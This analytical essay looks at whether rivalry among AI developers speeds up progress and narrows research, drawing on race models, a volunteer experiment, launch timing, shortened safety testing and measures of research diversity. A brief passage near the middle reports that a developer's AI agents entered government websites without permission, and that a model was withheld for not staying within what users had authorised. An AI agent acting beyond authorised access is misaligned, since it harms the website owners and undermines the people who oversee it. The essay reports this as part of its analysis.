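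The case also assumes that rivalry makes AI progress so fast. The signatories of the July statement blame competition, but Amodei attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI's growing part in its own development, which could happen inside a company with no rivals. Rivalry would then mainly explain why no company dares to use its newest model less in development. A common rule would remove that fear. But companies also hurry because new models bring in money and because their leaders expect AI to cure diseases. If those motives are stronger, developers would keep looking for ways around a speed limit even if every rival obeyed it.

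## How much does competition speed AI up?

The case for a common rule on pace is strongest if rivalry makes developers go much faster than they otherwise would. Economists have theoretical reasons to think it speeds them up at least somewhat. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, proves for a broad class of research contests that breakthroughs come sooner than would be best for the competitors as a group. But the size of the effect matters more for policy, because removing rivalry would achieve very little if it brings dangerous AI forward by three weeks and could be worth a great deal of trouble if it does so by four years.

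Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced over the past few years with only one company developing it. Researchers have instead built mathematical models of the race, and two of them have had volunteers play a simple version of it. The other evidence is how developers responded to rivals' launches.

### Cutting precautions to win

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

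Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n equal teams, that is one case in n, so the cost of carelessness shrinks as the field grows. Teams stop cutting where the gain and the cost balance:

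safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between AI teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities. Each team chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, which measures how much they mind a rival winning. If the result is 1 or more, they choose complete safety. With a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

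Information usually makes the danger worse. Using the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive, the chance of disaster in the same example is:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, setting its safety level at the gap to the second team divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. AI developers are fairly close to the public case, since they can test each other's products on release day and the leaders are at most a few months apart. However, they know less about each other's unreleased models.

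Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. With enmity at 0.5, a maximum capability of 4 and teams that know only their own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gets a different result about the number of competitors by changing who can cause the disaster. In his model every player ends up with a working product and they compete for a prize, but the least careful player determines the risk for all of them. One rival makes a developer much more reckless than it would be alone. Each further rival then makes everyone more careful, as long as players care much less about winning than about avoiding a catastrophe. With n players, the gain from a slightly stronger product is proportional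 to (n − 1) ÷ n², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five, because each player has less influence over who wins when there are more of them.

So whether a fourth or fifth developer adds to the danger depends on details that nobody has settled for AI. Both models can show how much safety a team would give up to arrive first, but because they leave out time, they can't show how many months earlier the technology arrives.

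### When racing is a bad bet for everyone

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which companies divide a limited supply of money, chips and staff between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. They hold the industry's total fixed and examine what happens when more companies share it.

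Splitting the same total resources among more companies moves resources from safety to speed, so total speed rises. A company with no rivals gains only an earlier finish by going faster. With one equal rival, it can also take some of the rival's 50% chance of finishing first, and with nine equal rivals, it can take some of their combined 90%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of companies, above which the danger is so great that companies expect to lose from the arrival of AGI. With fewer companies, each can expect to benefit. Companies race even when they expect to lose "because other firms are racing," Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part.

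In a made-up example, winning is worth 150 to a company and a catastrophe means a loss of 100. With two equal companies and a 25% chance of catastrophe, each expects 0.75 × ½ × 150 − 0.25 × 100, or a gain of about 31. With five companies and a 40% chance, each expects 0.6 × ⅕ × 150 − 0.4 × 100, or a loss of 22. A company that dropped out would expect to lose 38 if its exit lowered the risk only to 38%. All five would be better off if nobody built the technology, but none of them gains by leaving on its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a similar situation, which it calls the "suicide region", where competition forces companies to deploy quickly at an expected loss.

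This could explain why an executive would ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, but so could a wish to keep out smaller competitors.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but the effect on risk depends on the number of companies. With few companies, some of the extra resources go to safety, which can make the outcome safer. Dziuda therefore suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

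The model's assumption that total resources are fixed is the one that fits AI worst, because rivalry probably also makes companies and investors put in more. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Some of that is surely a response to what OpenAI and Google were buying. If so, rivalry speeds up AI by more than the model implies, because it increases total resources as well as shifting them towards speed.

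### Eighteen months against sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the timing of a race among three companies during what Gan calls the takeoff period. This period begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, chooses a share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

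The period lasts 18 months when the three companies race. It would last 69 months, nearly four times as long, under a common rule that set the same research share for all three.

Spending less on research delays a company by less than one might expect. If x is the percentage of computing power that goes to capability research and T is the length of the period in months, then:

2^(T ÷ 12) = 1 + √(50 ÷ x) × (2^(18 ÷ 12) − 1)

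The square root comes from Gan's assumption that research needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast. The powers of 2 come from the assumption that computing power doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year. At the racing share of 50%, T is 18 months. If a company halves its share to 25%, the square root is 1.41 and the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59. The left-hand side reaches 3.59 after 22.1 months. Halving the share therefore adds about four months to T. If computing power did not grow, it would add more than seven.

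In this model, people face some risk in every month that a capable AI system is in use, and more with each step to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. A year of safety research cuts both risks at every later stage to about 36% of what they would have been. Delay therefore makes things safer as long as the extra research removes more risk than the extra months of exposure add. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

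The company that arrives first is also more likely to win a commercial prize, which Gan sets at half the industry's final value. A company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins it 55% of the time.

Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before companies would accept it. At full speed, the danger over the whole period adds up to 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the three companies would accept the delay if it cut that number by at least 0.0025, enough to compensate them for getting their money a month later. A company that decides alone counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, since the other two bear the rest. This hazard externality triples the necessary cut to 0.0075. The company would also lose ground in the contest for the prize, which adds another 0.075. A racing company therefore accepts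 the delay only if it cuts the danger by about 0.083, or 33 times as much as under a common rule.

Gan works out what companies would do in several situations:

| Situation | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
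| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, prize doesn't reward speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 69 months come from a rule that would almost stop capability research at first. Research could then speed up again while still using only 0.06% of computing power, because total computing power would have grown nearly 3,000-fold by the end, and 0.06% of it would be more than three times what a racing company used at the start. No major developer has proposed a rule this strict. The version with at most a year's delay is much closer to what Amodei wants, and it cuts the risk from 75% to 47%.

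If a common rule also required every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, the risk would fall from 6% to 4.1%. If the companies spent that much on safety but still raced, putting all the rest into capability research, the risk would be 53.6%. Extra safety work makes speed less dangerous, so racing companies go faster and lose part of the benefit. Gan therefore expects the safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September to have no effect on pace.

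### What the 69 months depend on

Gan took the 18 months that racing companies would need, the number of companies (three) and the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project's illustration of a takeoff, which the group itself called highly uncertain. Gan also assumed that racing companies would put half of their computing power into capability research, then worked out how strongly the prize must reward speed for them to choose that share. Only the behaviour under other arrangements, such as the 69 months, is a result of Gan's calculations. Gan calls all of it an illustrative scenario.

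If takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, companies don't settle on putting 50% into research, however much they gain by arriving first. The same total danger falls in fewer months, so each month spent near a dangerous level is riskier and hurrying through it becomes more attractive. Takeoff could plausibly be this short, since the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months. When Gan keeps the original prize and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, the companies put 95% into research.

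The fit also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Companies would then put more than half of their computing power into capability research even if the prize did not reward speed, because they would have little to fear from going fast. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give a median risk of 5% to 10%, though those surveys didn't ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous. How much competition explains AI companies' speed therefore depends heavily on how risky the people who run them think it is. Only fierce competition could explain why they would go so fast if they think the risk is 75%, but they would hurry even without it if they think the risk is 5%.

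Gan also tried to divide the extra risk between the contest and the hazard externality, which is the danger companies create but don't count. If the prize stops rewarding speed, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the drop that a common rule would achieve. But if companies first have to count all the danger they create, the risk falls to 33%, and ending the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the drop. The contest's share depends on the order because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including its gain in the contest. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the drop, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%.

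The most important omission from Gan's model is probably the money companies earn during the takeoff. Its companies care only about what they own when the takeoff ends, so they gain nothing from selling better models in the meantime. Real companies sell new models right away, so they would probably go much faster than Gan's common rule even without rivals. If so, the difference between 18 and 69 months overstates the effect of competition.

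Gan also finds that a race would slow if every company published all its capability findings at once. Nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up all of them, so each would bear the full danger its work created. They would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Armstrong and colleagues warn that information raises the danger, but their warning concerns information about how close a rival is, which gives a company more reason to hurry. A company that receives everything its rival knows is no longer behind. Real publication is slower and less complete. A developer that releases its findings months later still has a head start until then, and foreign rivals can use the findings too.

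Restraint by one company helps less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to 0.06% while the others choose freely, the others go down from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect rivals to slow down if one company convincingly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small step only if the prize is large enough compared with what every company keeps, and they speed up if it is smaller. Gan's companies choose a pace once and keep it, while Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies keep adjusting their speed, so both may pause.

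### Volunteers in a race

All these models depend on assumptions about how people in a race behave. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online, 44% of them South African, and paired them to play rival technology companies.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, about 2 a round against 1. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and neither player knew which would be the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, far more than anyone could expect to earn from the rounds.

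The winner could then lose everything. The chance of this rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who generally disliked risk would choose it less often. But people in the two groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

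The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that players tended to copy a rival's Unsafe choice. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. For a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that raises the chance to about 65%.

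The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but chance alone would produce an effect that large nearly one time in 20. When the analysis left out players' first choices, the effect was smaller and could easily have been chance. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a longer lead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play. These data don't establish that falling behind makes people reckless, though it may well do so.

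A larger problem for measuring the effect of competition is that every player had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only how risky it was to be Unsafe, so they could not see how people would have played alone. A comparison group that earned the same prize for covering a set distance with no opponent could have shown this. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas people worry about AI accidents mainly because they would harm others. The copying is still worth taking seriously, because developers watch each other's releases at least as closely as these players watched each other.

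### Launches and tests

The leading developers release models often. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that, for the five developers that have held the frontier since 2023, the median time between one developer's successive advances on a benchmark is between 2.6 and 4.8 months.

AI companies also tend to launch models at around the same time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all announced new models on 2 September 2026, according to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026). On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other, days after the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. Taboga (2026) writes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that American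 companies responded to Moonshot's July release of Kimi K3 with rapid releases of their own.

Some same-day launches would happen by chance. If two companies each launched something on 15 of the year's 250 working days, picked at random, they would share a launch day about once a year. Three such companies would all launch on the same day about once in 18 years, so the launches on 2 September look like more than luck. But a company may finish a model weeks before launching it. Some observers think American companies hold models back to launch when their rivals do, although Taboga notes that nobody has publicly confirmed it. If they do, rivalry brings products to customers sooner without speeding up research.

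Governments also influence release dates. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, after a preview that it had limited to trusted partners at the US government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*).

Shorter testing is better evidence that rivalry affects the work itself. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said the company should be more cautious,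 "not less", as models grew more capable.

The sources were anonymous, and people who run tests usually want more time. The comparison is also a little unfair, since GPT-4 was a much larger leap than most later releases, and a company that launches something every few months cannot test each model for six months. Still, a few days is very short. Outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

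That same month OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to announce the change and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. The company thus named competitors as a possible reason for lower standards, but the clause doesn't shorten any test until OpenAI invokes it.

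Other evidence suggests that developers sometimes slow down despite competition. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company had stopped training its most advanced models the week before, after its agents entered government websites without permission. It had also delayed parts of an earlier Astra model by several weeks to build stronger protections. OpenAI had other reasons to look careful, because its president was due at the White House the next day and politicians in both parties were calling for limits. But it did all this while Anthropic and Google were selling strong new models, so a developer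 can accept a delay of at least a few weeks even under competition.

Competition may improve some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that build products on another company's AI. These businesses pay for mistakes such as offensive replies or bad legal advice, and competition generally leads them to spend more on preventing mistakes than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that supplies the underlying AI may still spend too little, because it doesn't receive all the benefit. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, for which customers cannot easily tell a careful supplier from a careless one.

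### Separating racing from other causes

The industry's progress sped up in April 2024, at about the time GPT-4 lost the first place it had long held. This timing fits surprisingly well with the idea that developers hurry when the lead is contested.

But reasoning models arrived at roughly the same time, and computing power was growing throughout. On Gan's assumptions, more computing power makes research 90% faster in about 11 months, even if no company tries harder. An outsider who sees only the models' scores cannot tell these causes apart.

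The most useful additional figure would be the share of computing power that each developer gives to capability research each month. In Gan's model, rivalry affects that share, while extra computing power speeds up research whatever the share is. If developers raised the share after a rival's launch and lowered it when their lead was secure, rivalry would be the likely cause. If the share stayed flat while progress accelerated, more computing power or better methods would be more likely causes. Nobody outside the companies can make this comparison yet. METR's check at Anthropic, which the company dropped, could have been a first step.

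Developers could also record when they finish training, finish testing and release each model. A company that releases a finished model early in response to a rival will have a shorter wait between training and release, but its training dates will not move. A company that speeds up its research will finish its next model sooner. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have each developer publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. Comparing these times between models released soon after a rival's and other models would show whether developers regularly spend less time on testing when they are under competitive pressure.

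Even with good records, the effect of competition would be hard to isolate, because rivals' launches and a company's own progress often have the same cause, such as a new chip that reaches everyone at once. Researchers would learn more from an event that removed a competitor for reasons unrelated to the research. The US government came close to creating one in 2026, when it had Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on security grounds. But the restriction covered only access to finished models and ended within weeks, so OpenAI and Google had little reason to change their research plans. A much better test would be a rival losing its chips for a year, if the other developers had already been keeping monthly records.

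## Does competition widen or narrow the lines of research?

Five laboratories with different ideas are more likely to solve a problem than five with the same idea. Competition could push laboratories apart, because one that pursues an idea nobody else has might keep the whole reward, or together, because the most profitable idea attracts everyone. Philosophers and economists have worked out when each happens, and other researchers have measured how varied AI research is.

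### How rivals can spread out

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who all want to find the structure of an important molecule. They agree that X-rays are more likely to reveal it than guesswork with models, so each of them sensibly uses X-rays, and they all fail because only guesswork would have worked. In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize. Some of them try guesswork because few rivals are using it, which gives them a better chance of the prize if it works. Their selfishness makes their country more likely to find the structure.

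The same reasoning applies to ten AI programmes choosing between two methods of solving a problem. If n programmes work on method A, its chance of success is 0.6n ÷ (n + 1), which is 30% for one programme and approaches 60% as more join. Method B is half as likely to succeed with the same number of programmes, so its chance with m programmes is 0.3m ÷ (m + 1). If a method succeeds, the programmes working on it share a prize of 1 equally. The last column of the table assumes that one method's failure doesn't affect the other's chances.

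| Programmes on A | Programmes on B | Each on A expects | Each on B expects | Chance that at least one method works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.055 | – | 54.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.060 | 0.150 | 60.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 62.7% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 63.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 63.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 62.5% |

If all ten programmes start on method A, one can almost triple its expected reward by moving to B, and two more will follow. With seven on A and three on B, each programme expects a reward of 0.075 and would get less by switching. This split also gives the best chance that at least one method works, although nobody planned it. If the two methods cannot both work, as Kitcher assumed, the best split is six and four, which gives a 75.4% chance of success. Rivals still settle at seven and three, which gives 75.0%.

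The result depends on the prizes. Suppose A leads to a product that sells better, so its prize is 3, while society still only wants the problem solved. With all ten programmes on A, each has an expected prize of 0.164, and a programme that switched to B would expect only 0.150. All ten therefore stay on A, and the chance of a solution falls from 63% to 55%. If A's prize were 2 instead of 3, one programme would remain on B and the chance would be 61%.

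Crowding also reduces each researcher's reward, because most of the credit in science goes to whoever is first, and a latecomer to a crowded problem is unlikely to be first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this custom as a way of allocating effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. The custom is milder in practice than it sounds. Hill and Stein (2020), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that structural biologists who lost races got less attention but were only 2.5% less likely to publish.

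The penalty for choosing the same method as others may be even smaller in the AI industry, because customers buy from imitators as well as pioneers. In the extreme case, every programme using a successful method would earn the full prize, however many others had used it. All ten programmes would then choose A even with equal prizes, since its chance of success is always higher. Competition spreads research out only when programmes that share a successful method earn little, and a developer that matches the leader's newest model a few months later can still earn a great deal.

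Some methods also show little promise until several programmes work on them. Kitcher found that a large community can then get stuck on one method, because no programme gains by switching on its own. Suppose A reaches its full 60% chance of success with four programmes, while B has a 5% chance with one, 15% with two and 25% with three. If all ten programmes work on A, each has an expected payoff of 0.060. A programme that switched to B alone would expect 0.050, so it stays, but two that switched together would expect 0.075 each. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can move several teams at once. A large AI company could do this more easily than a university group, if its managers wanted to.

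### Too many researchers on the best problems

Competing programmes can crowd onto the same problem even when every prize equals the discovery's value to society. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows this for researchers who choose among different problems that are all worth solving. Suppose A and B in the example are now separate problems, and solving A is worth three times as much to society as solving B. All ten programmes still choose A, and the expected total value is 1.64. With eight on A and two on B, it would be 1.80, or 10% more.

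The loss arises because the tenth programme on A earns more than it adds. It raises the chance of solving A from 54.0% to 54.5%, which adds 0.016 to the total, but its own expected reward is 0.164. Nine-tenths of that would otherwise have gone to the other nine programmes, whereas the first programme on B takes no reward from others. Competition therefore exaggerates the appeal of the most rewarding problems, which Hopenhayn and Squintani call "hot". A problem can be hot because it is valuable or because it is easy.

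From a rough calculation with assumed values, they estimate that a better division of researchers could produce up to about 20% more. The loss from a poor division can be much larger when researchers move on to new problems after each discovery, for two reasons. Whenever somebody solves a popular problem, everyone else working on it has to spend resources starting on another. And a valuable problem will still be there next year, so society could often safely leave it for a while, but a company that waits may lose it to a rival.

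Their smallest example has two researchers and two rounds. One problem is worth 3 and the other 1. In each round, a researcher working alone on either problem has a 3 in 8 chance of solving it, and two working together have a 1 in 2 chance. Over the two rounds, the two researchers' expected combined payoff is 2.55 if they start on different problems and 2.50 if they both start on the more valuable one. But if one starts on the more valuable problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from starting on the lesser one, so both choose the more valuable one.

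Patents would not correct this, because they give an inventor rights over a solution, and the crowding happens while the problem is still open. Acemoglu's proposals would not be enough either, since they correct prices that ignore harm to bystanders, and this model has no such harm. Somebody would have to pay researchers to take the less popular problems, or the researchers would have to agree on who takes which.

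### Measuring the variety of AI research

The best-known attempt to measure whether AI research has narrowed, *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020), is now dated. It identified about 100,000 AI papers among 1.84 million posted on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020. Software grouped words that often appear together in the abstracts into topics, of which the study kept 557. The paper then measured variety in three ways: how evenly the papers were spread over topics, how different the topics were from one another, and a combination of the two.

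On the first and third measures, variety rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. The second measure rose earlier and more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues generally found the same pattern when they tried other ways of selecting papers and finding topics, though some versions showed a decline at the end. So despite the paper's title, AI research was more varied in 2020 than in 2012. Variety stalled even though the number of papers grew rapidly. Sixty per cent of the AI papers dated from after 2018, and one might have expected so many new researchers to bring new subjects.

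Papers with a company co-author were less varied than the rest on every measure, even in samples of equal size. They concentrated on language, images, search and advertising, and on the computing that large models need. University papers focused more on medicine, law and ethics, and on methods other than deep learning (training neural networks with many layers).

The difference between companies and universities is less certain when the researchers compare individual organisations. They studied 188 organisations with at least 75 papers each, adjusting for the number of papers and the year. On the first and third measures, companies were narrower in all twelve versions of the calculation, but the difference was clearly larger than chance could produce in only three. The least varied organisations for their size included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.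 OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* notes that these universities are among the companies' main collaborators.

This comparison shows a difference between kinds of employer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition. Academics compete too, for citations and jobs, and a company with no rivals might have a narrower programme than five rivals combined. Nobody can observe the same field both with and without competition. Klinger and colleagues could also study only the research that companies chose to publish.

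### One number to compete over

A narrow measure of success could make rivals converge even without a large commercial prize. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the history of AI research from 1956 to 2021 through interviews, archives and counts of papers on each method from 1993 to 2018. In the early decades, researchers pursued many theories of intelligence, and the rival camps could not agree on what counted as progress. After funding collapsed in the 1980s, American government funders introduced benchmarks, tests that rank every method by its accuracy on the same examples.

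Benchmarks made progress easy to see, and several families of methods competed on them for 25 years. Then in 2012 the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Its design was close to that of a 1989 network, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. From 2013 the number of papers on deep learning rose sharply while the numbers on other methods stayed flat, so the other methods' share of the fast-growing field shrank.

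Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. They argue that benchmarks encourage it because the safest way to publish a record score is to make a small improvement to the method that holds the record. Companies had a similar reason to stay with one approach. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, whereas a new idea might never arrive.

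This way of working has a serious case in its favour. Koch and Peterson themselves think that giving up some freedom to explore helped AI advance so quickly, which is close to the opposite of Polanyi's view. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the deep learning revolution as a triumph for benchmarks. *Position* (2026) is much more critical, arguing that rankings often depend on the choice of test and that chance differences between training runs can exceed the improvement a paper reports. If so, researchers may all follow a small lead that isn't real. This can hardly explain the move to deep learning, since AlexNet won by so much, but it could explain which variant of deep learning everyone adopts next.

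According to *From inference to prediction* (2026), the number of papers using deep learning has grown faster than total scientific output in the life, health, physical and social sciences since 2015. The number using older statistical methods, such as linear regression, has stagnated or grown more slowly than output in their fields. But logistic regression, which estimates the odds of an outcome from a few known factors, is still well established in medicine, which has its own standards for accepting a result. Different standards of success may therefore preserve variety in research methods more reliably than the number of competitors does.

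Koch and Peterson's history ends when building ever larger models was still the dominant idea. François Chollet, an AI researcher they interviewed, expected the field to look for new directions only after that idea stopped producing progress. Something like this has since happened, as developers have moved much of their computing power from pre-training to post-training. But several of them made the change within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model. Competition seems to have made the developers change direction at around the same time, though it did not prevent the change.

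### Who can afford to explore

A few companies now have most of the resources for testing ideas at full scale. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* gives industry's share of several parts of AI research:

| Measure | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at ten leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| New AI PhDs who went to work in industry | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
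| Largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Best result on each of 20 benchmarks, alone or with a university | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

More recent figures show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models in 2025. Companies made 87 of them on their own, and universities made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42. The list favours models that set records or attract many citations, so a small model that tries an unusual idea would probably not be on it.

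Industry produces a much smaller share of papers than of large models. Universities can still propose new methods, but they seldom have the means to test them at the scale that companies use. In 2021, industry's models on a well-known image benchmark were on average 29 times larger than universities' models. A promising idea can therefore fail to spread because nobody who believes in it can afford to test it at that scale. Developers could help by lending computing power for such tests, which would cost them less than training a second frontier model.

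Research can stay varied even when industry does a large share of it, because five companies could pursue five approaches. The larger problem is that outsiders can no longer easily check whether they do.

### Repeated work behind closed doors

In 2020, developers published the training code of about as many notable models as they kept private. In 2025, they withheld it for 80 of 95 notable models and made it fully open for four, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size of their largest models and the amount of data they train them on. When results stay private, a company may spend months trying an idea without knowing that it has already failed elsewhere.

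Hopenhayn and Squintani's model allows for repeated work. Competitors often solve the same intermediate problems and keep their solutions secret, so twice as many researchers will usually make a discovery less than twice as fast. If the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the number of researchers, as Gan assumes it does with computing power, doubling them makes discovery only 41% faster. Some of that shortfall would exist even in one well-run laboratory, because good ideas become harder to find. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of it comes from repeated work.

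A joint project could avoid repetition, but it wouldn't necessarily spend the savings on trying more approaches. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2024) models two companies choosing which of many possible approaches to fund, when only one will work. Suppose there are 100 equally likely approaches and each company can afford 40. If 30 of their choices are the same, the two cover 50 approaches and have a 50% chance of finding the right one. With the same money, a joint venture could cover 80. It could also cover the same 50, or fewer, and keep the savings.

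Brunner and colleagues find that a joint venture widens research when its members compete only weakly in selling their products, or when borrowing is expensive. Otherwise, each company would gain more from being the only one with a new product than the two would gain in total from both having it, so the joint venture explores less than the companies did as rivals.

AI companies compete hard for customers, and the leading ones have raised enormous sums, which suggests that a joint venture might narrow their research. But the same model can apply to a shortage of staff or laboratory capacity instead of money. If chips limit AI developers, avoiding repeated experiments could free enough chips to test ideas that nobody is testing now. An agreement between rivals to share failed experiments would provide some of this benefit without merging their research.

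Publishing everything also has drawbacks. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models academics who decide whether to leave their usual work for an important problem. If they can publish partial results, some may join for the easy stages and drop out before the hard final stage, which can then take longer than if only a complete solution had counted. Sharing can also make attempts more alike, just as Polanyi's puzzle-solvers become less independent the more they see of each other's work. Secrecy wastes effort, but some companies working in isolation may find a different route to the same result.

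### Convergence because one method works better

The simplest explanation for similar research programmes is that they have all found the right approach. The OECD accepts that concentration "might simply be making research more efficient" by keeping researchers away from dead ends. It is hard to argue that the field should have kept equal numbers of people on every method after 2012, and Kitcher's model doesn't imply that it should have.

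In the example with ten programmes and equal prizes, all ten should work on A only if B's chance of success could never exceed about 2%, however many tried it. But competing programmes will all abandon B if that maximum is below about 11%. Between those two values, at least one programme should try B, but none will. This lowers the chance of a solution by at most about two percentage points, so convergence does little harm if everyone has judged B correctly.

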